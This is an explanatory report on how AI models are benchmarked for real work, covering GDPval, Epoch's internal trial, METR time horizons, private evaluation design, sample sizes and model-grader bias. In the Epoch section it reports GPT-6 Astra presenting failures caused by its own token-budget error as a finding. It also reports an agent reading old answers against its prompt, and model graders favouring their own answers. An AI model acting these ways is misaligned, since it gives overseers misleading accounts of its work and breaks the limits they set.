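A test that scored each part separately would give this agent 70%. If its success rate on each part rose to 90%, it would complete about 35% of projects. Scores on the Remote Labor Index could therefore stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly, even if agents improved steadily on the individual parts.

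The tests also suit different buyers. A law firm whose staff will revise every draft needs only a good start from the model, so GDPval suits it better. A shop owner who wants a finished website and can't repair one needs a test more like the Remote Labor Index.

Neither test shows that a model could take over a profession. Brand and Burnham reviewed both for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) and concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained to show this. They expect models that improve on the tests to become more useful in practice too. This is plausible, but they based it on their judgement of the tasks and had no measured outcomes to support it. Zhu's statistical study of other scores found that economic benchmarks add little to what a general average predicts.

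### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real work from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ranking at the top of a broad index therefore didn't mean a model could acceptably replace Epoch's staff.

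Epoch described an earlier round of the same project in more detail in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

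Epoch graded the models' work against rubrics listing requirements that it would also apply to a person's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. A model would have to meet all of them before Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

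A score of 65% doesn't necessarily mean that models can do two-thirds of the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A report like that might satisfy most of a rubric, with a clear chart and tidy prose, and still mislead its readers. Finding the mistake would take someone who knew the subject.

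Models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a crowded chart, while a designer given the same task made a simple one. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. The results therefore rank models broadly as public benchmarks do, but they suggest that the strongest models can finish much less work alone than their benchmark scores imply.

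Epoch's 11 tasks, all from its own work, are weak evidence of how useful a model would be to anyone else. If a model fails all of 11 tasks drawn at random from a company's work, its true success rate could still be as high as about 24%. Epoch's tasks were not drawn at random, and several came from the same area. Epoch also publishes charts and research for a living, so it may hold both to stricter standards than a company that needs a graph for an internal meeting.

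Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps a test useful for tracking the tasks they can't yet do, but it also means that a result like "models failed every task" partly reflects which tasks were left. A company that wants to know how much of its work AI can do would also need to count the automated tasks.

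### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it should have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The model itself usually works several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI agent six times per task, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simplified notation,

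p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is 50%.

If H is 40 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks but reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because an accurate one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

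The curve also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose work resembles the first third would find GPT-5 far more dependable than a model that succeeds half the time.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues on abilities relevant to automating AI research. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), Faisal relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

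At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled a little less than twice a year, so it grew less than fourfold annually. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Models have since reached roughly 40 hours, although the update's new tasks make the comparison inexact.

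The individual estimates have always been rough. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. These intervals are too wide to show which of two leading models is better. They matter less for the long-run trend, which is based on many models and on growth far larger than the errors.

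### Checkable work and work that needs judgement

METR measures its horizon mainly on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic graders. It warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running tests on it. Horizons can differ by orders of magnitude between fields.

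The November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

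Models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". A design could perhaps be competent enough to pass and still not be worth running, which might reconcile this improvement with the finding that none of the designs was useful. The labels also don't show how fast models are improving, because nobody knows how far apart "clearly below" and "borderline above" are. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

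OpenAI similarly reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about why. The employees' tasks may have been harder, or the models may be weak at work without a clear test of success.

Training methods give some support to the second explanation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Benchmark makers also prefer checkable tasks, because a program can grade thousands of attempts overnight. Public scores therefore come disproportionately from the kind of work that training improves most. A bank that wants a model to reconcile accounts can expect more of the progress on benchmarks to carry over to its work than a bank that wants advice on which business to close.

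### What realism costs

Human grading is slow. Each comparison in *GDPval* took more than an hour on average, and OpenAI collected nine for each of the 220 tasks. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one expert.

Long tasks also take a lot of expert time to set up. METR's January set had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. According to METR's January update, METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing three experts on each of 30 week-long tasks would take 90 weeks of expert work.

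Realistic tests are especially weak for individual buyers because they have few tasks. With the 220 public tasks in *GDPval*, an overall score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. But an accounting firm interested in one occupation would have only five tasks, so one changed verdict could move the score by 20 points. The other 1,100 tasks are unpublished, which keeps other developers from training on them, but OpenAI owns them and has access to them.

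Disagreement between graders adds another error. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and experts make mistakes independently. If two experts agree 71% of the time, each must be right about 82% of the time. A model whose work was truly better on 90% of tasks would then win only about 76% of comparisons. Having more graders vote on each task can reduce this error, but it costs more, and on matters of taste there may be no right answer.

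Even the most expensive of these tests leaves out much of what an employee knows. METR's human testers received the same instructions as the AI agents and were usually new to the project. That makes the comparison fair, but METR thinks the completion times it recorded for them probably exceed what professionals would need for equivalent work in their own jobs. A task that takes a newcomer 40 hours might take an experienced employee 15, so a model that completes it would have done only about two days of the employee's work.

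Colleagues and consequences are harder to add to a test. An employee who is unsure what a client meant can ask, and one who sends the wrong budget hears about it the following week. In *GDPval* and Epoch's October round, the test ends when the model submits its work, so the scores don't measure whether the model can learn from a client's complaint or whether its spreadsheet breaks when the client adds a row the next month.

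## When is it reasonable to rely on public scores, and what should be added?

A public score is enough when the gap between two models is large, the test resembles the job, and the buyer can easily reverse a wrong choice. A company that needs routine fixes to Python code can safely rule out a model that solves 30% of SWE-bench Verified if others solve more than 90%. The same leaderboard is little help if the models are 2 points apart, or if the job is answering patients' letters. The company may then need a private evaluation, an unpublished test built from its own work.

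Microsoft similarly advises developers to use benchmarks to shortlist models and their own test to choose one. It also suggests using public scores to catch a bad update. If a model's new version scores 70% on a test where the old one scored 85%, something has probably gone wrong. Hugging Face recommends looking at several leaderboards and comparing models of similar size, because larger models often score higher but cost more to run.

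A programmer who can change models in a menu can try the top-ranked model for a week. When managers move a whole team to that model, according to Microsoft, instructions that worked with the old model can stop working, and nobody blames the switch because the new model scored higher.

### When a private evaluation repays its cost

Suppose a company will give 5,000 tasks a year to one of two models with the same price. One model will succeed on 10 more of every 100 tasks than the other, and each failure costs $20 in staff time. Choosing the wrong model costs 5,000 × 0.10 × $20 = $10,000 a year. Model A has the better public scores, and the company thinks there is a 70% chance that A is the better model for its work.

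| How the company chooses | Chance of the wrong model | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Takes A because of its public score | 30% | $3,000 |
| Follows a test that picks the better model 85% of the time | 15% | $1,500 |

The test would save the company $1,500 in its first year, before the cost of running it. Thirty tasks can give roughly this accuracy, as a later calculation shows. If staff need five minutes to judge each of the 60 answers, at $60 an hour, grading costs $300. The company still gains if preparing the tasks and running the models costs less than $1,200. With 500 tasks a year, the test would save only $150, which is less than the cost of grading, so the company should choose A without testing. With 50,000 tasks, it would save $15,000.

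A test has no value if its result can't change the choice. Suppose A's public lead were so large that the company was 90% sure A was better. If the test then favoured B, there would still be a 61% chance that A was better, so the company would keep A. Being able to switch later also makes a test less valuable. If the company would notice a bad choice within a month and could change models for free, the mistake would cost about $830 and the test would save about $125.

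### Building the test

Tasks should come from real work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to collect a small, representative set from real failures, according to hapticpaper's summary (2026). Past failures are useful for checking that an old mistake has not returned. They are poorly suited to comparing models, because the current model has already failed every task and an equally good rival will probably look better. For a comparison, the company should draw tasks at random from its records and add work that staff have never given to an AI, since logs of past AI use leave that out.

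Microsoft suggests starting with five to ten common tasks that some models can complete and others can't. These tasks make differences between models easier to see, but scores on them won't show how much of the ordinary workload a model can handle.

The company should write down what counts as success before anyone sees an answer. Otherwise reviewers may adjust the standard to fit the answer they like. It should also decide how large a lead would justify switching. The standard can also be wrong. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a study of agents that run engineering software, had mistakes in its own tasks, which the researchers found because an agent's results disagreed with the tasks. Reviewers should check some passes as well as the failures, because checking only the failures misses errors that raise scores.

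A company should test models in the harness it will deploy, with the same instructions, tools and limits. The power electronics study also found that the harness has to enforce important rules, because the prompt alone did not stop one agent from reading old answers. The researchers kept separate records of what the model proposed and what the software did, and recalculated the results themselves instead of trusting the agent's report.

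Reviewers should not know which model wrote which answer, and removing the names and shuffling the answers takes almost no effort. In *may the codeforces be with you*, a Wisconsin School of Business article on coding contests, a researcher describes how people judge code differently once they know who wrote it. Reviewers who have read that one model is the best may also judge answers differently if they know which model wrote them.

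Each model should attempt each task several times. Microsoft points out that developers can rely more on a steady score of about 75% than on one that swings between 60% and 90%. However, repeating the same tasks is not a substitute for adding more tasks.

The company also needs to record fees and review time, because a model with a higher fee can cost less per successful task. Suppose two models each succeed on 80% of tasks. The first costs $1 per task and needs six minutes of review, and the second costs $3 and needs two minutes. If review costs $60 an hour, each success costs $8.75 with the first model and $6.25 with the second. It also helps to record token counts, so that costs can be recalculated when prices change. *AstaBench* (2025), a test of research agents, applies one fixed price list to every entry to keep costs comparable.

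### How many tasks?

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed when both models attempt the same ones. In simplified notation it is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the true difference between the models' success rates, and d is the share of tasks on which one succeeds and the other fails. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a 10-point difference between models that disagree on 30% of tasks,

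N = 7.84 × (0.30 − 0.01) / 0.01 ≈ 228

So the company needs about 230 tasks to detect a 10-point difference. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 930 tasks, and a 20-point difference only about 50. If the models disagreed on 15% of tasks instead of 30%, about 110 tasks would be enough to detect a 10-point difference.

Kotawala shows that users of three common sample-size formulas and programs get half the number of tasks they need if they adjust the output for paired data in the obvious way. In one example, they would plan for 515 tasks when they need 1,028.

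A company can sometimes stop a test early. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed past results and found that reaching the same verdicts as the full benchmark took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld (a test of agents that use apps), 25% in tau-bench and 90% in SWE-bench Verified. Huang's method allows a comparison to end as "unresolved". A company should allow this too, because a forced verdict on two similar models is close to random.

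### What a team can learn from 30 tasks

If two models get different results on 30% of 30 tasks, only nine tasks help show which model is better. With so few disagreements, the team should use an exact calculation, as the Python library described in *evalci* (2026) does when there are fewer than 25. Only a split of 8 to 1 or 9 to 0 would pass the 5% significance threshold. If one model were truly 10 points better, a split that uneven would occur about one time in seven.

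But the better model would still win at least five of the nine disagreements about 86% of the time. Thirty tasks are therefore too few to prove a 10-point difference, but they are often sufficient for making a good choice, which is all the company in the cost example needed.

A small test also shows what kinds of mistakes a model makes, how long its work takes to review and whether the instructions are clear. A model that succeeds on only three of 30 tasks is not ready to work alone. Rare but serious mistakes are harder to rule out, because a model that makes none in 30 tasks could still make them in up to about 10% of tasks.

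### How private tests go wrong

Small samples become more misleading when a team tries many models. If ten models would each succeed on 70% of a company's work, and their results were independent, the best would score about 83% on average on a 30-task test. In practice, models tend to fail the same tasks, which reduces this overestimate. A team can check the winning model on new tasks, and it should also set some tasks aside if it adjusts its prompts to the test.

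The person who builds the test may favour a model they have used for a year, for example. They know what it does well and how to phrase requests for it, so they may unintentionally choose tasks and prompts that suit it. A colleague with no preference could draw the tasks at random, and the tester could spend the same amount of time adjusting prompts for each model.

Staff who grade answers bring their own tastes. A lawyer who writes short letters may mark down a long one that a client would find clearer. Having people from two teams grade some of the same answers shows how much the result depends on the reviewer. If the work is for customers, at least some reviewers should be customers.

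Outsiders usually can't check the result of a private test. This matters little when a company uses the test only to choose a model for itself, though a manager can still ask another team to regrade a sample. It matters more when a seller publishes the result. Ganhotra points to Cursor, a code editor company that advertised its Composer 2.5 model in May 2026 with scores on its own benchmark, CursorBench. Buyers couldn't tell whether Cursor had chosen tasks that suited its product.

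### Can another model do the grading?

Using a model as the grader makes a large private test affordable, but the model may favour its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

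All eight graders favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol ranked its own answer above 89.5% of the other models' answers, while the eight graders together placed Sol fourth. A hospital that used Sol as its only grader could easily have chosen the wrong model.

Hiding the authors' names did not eliminate self-preference, which averaged 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them revealed. The graders probably responded to a familiar style or way of reasoning. The researchers had not finished their blind review by physicians, so the study can't show which ranking a doctor would prefer.

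Choosing a different model from the same family may not help. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models, and no grader graded its own answers. Each family still gave models from its own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than the other families gave them. The order of the answers mattered even more, and swapping it changed the graders' verdicts on 55% of pairs. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong family preference among its graders, so the effect may depend on the task.

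Agreement figures can make a grader look better than it is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as graders and recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Graders that matched human verdicts about 85% of the time had a reported kappa of about 0.48. Chance explains only part of this gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 if three verdicts were equally common. The 85% leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. A buyer should therefore ask how a grader handles ties as well as how often it agrees with people.

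A consistent grader can still be inaccurate. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost the same verdicts every time but chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. The best graders had almost no position bias.

The evidence on whether longer answers rank higher is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers, while Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Longer medical answers may have ranked better because they were more complete, since completeness was one of the grading criteria.

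Model graders work much better when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had cheap and expensive models grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese exams. When the graders had the official marking scheme, the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and Lin found no preference for long answers or for answers from a grader's own model family. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well cut the graders' reliability from 0.89 to 0.63 and raised scores by about 7 points.

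A detailed checklist is less certain to help. According to Ansari and colleagues, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persisted even with fully objective criteria. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer checklists made model graders agree more with each other but not with people. But in *SecRespond* (2026), a test of responses to cyberattacks, scores from three model graders with a detailed checklist had a correlation of 0.96 with a security expert's. This may be because checking whether an agent found a hacked account is easier than judging whether a letter is tactful. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that agreement between models and people came closest to the level of agreement among people when a grader could verify the criterion.

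A company that compares invoice totals can grade answers with a program, and one with reliable reference answers can use a cheap model. For matters of judgement, it should use graders from several model families, show each pair of answers in both orders and have people grade a sample. The sample need not be expensive, as expert grading to check the model grader for *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, cost about $1.50 per item for each expert, or $221 in total. The grader agreed with the experts 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.59.

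### Proposals for better public scores

Ganhotra's rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with the results of any task review, any unstated requirements found in the tests, the results of checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Developers would have to do the same for their internal benchmarks. OpenAI has published its overall findings on SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task, so readers can't recalculate a model's score with the broken tasks removed. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation beside the SWE-Bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement, but buyers can't tell from that note how many points to subtract.

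An audit trail addresses faulty tasks and hidden contamination. It does not make the tasks more like a buyer's work, and the cleaner subset may be too small to separate models, as with the 26 corrected airline tasks in tau-bench. The benchmark's owner would normally pay for the audit, but developers who advertise the scores could reasonably share the cost. In OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro audit, reviewing the 286 flagged tasks took 1,430 hours of work if each of the five engineers spent an hour on each task.

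Held-out tests run by a third party make it harder for developers to train on the answers or choose a favourable harness. Pigott holds out most of the tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE and checked the test for similarity to 93 public benchmark datasets. But readers can't inspect the private tasks for faults, so they have to trust the tester. A developer may also see the tasks when the tester sends them to a model on the developer's servers. A tester that charges developers depends on the companies it ranks. Buyers or governments could pay instead, but a buyer has little reason to contribute if the results are free.

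Regularly renewed tasks reduce memorisation, because a model can't have trained on a fix that developers wrote after its training ended. *SWE-rebench* (2025) collects new coding tasks automatically, runs every model five times in one harness and marks results that leaked answers may have affected. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) also adds new tasks continuously. New tasks can still have tests that reject good fixes, and automatic collection could add more of these tests. Scores from different months may also differ because the tasks became harder or easier, so progress is difficult to measure unless older models are run on the new tasks too.

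The operator has to pay for those runs at each renewal. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one run of SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars. At $300 a run, testing 20 models five times each on a set of that size would cost $30,000. *EarlyEval* proposes reducing such costs by predicting an attempt's result and stopping the attempt early.

Limits on private submissions address a problem that new tasks alone don't remove. Every entry on a leaderboard reveals something about its held-out test set, as Lin, Campos and colleagues warn in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (2022). A developer that submits two versions learns which scored better and can keep the changes that helped, even if they help only on that test. *The Ladder* (2015) described the same problem in machine-learning contests.

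Limiting how many variants a developer can submit also reduces the advantage of publishing only the best one. On Arena, the best of ten identical models would start with a score about 10 points too high after 3,000 votes each, while the best of three would start about 5 points too high. The limit costs little to run, but developers would lose feedback, and a leaderboard that sells evaluations might lose income. Developers could also get around the limit by paying their own voters to compare variants before submitting one. The limit would not change what voters reward, so a model could still win fairly because its answers are pleasant to read.
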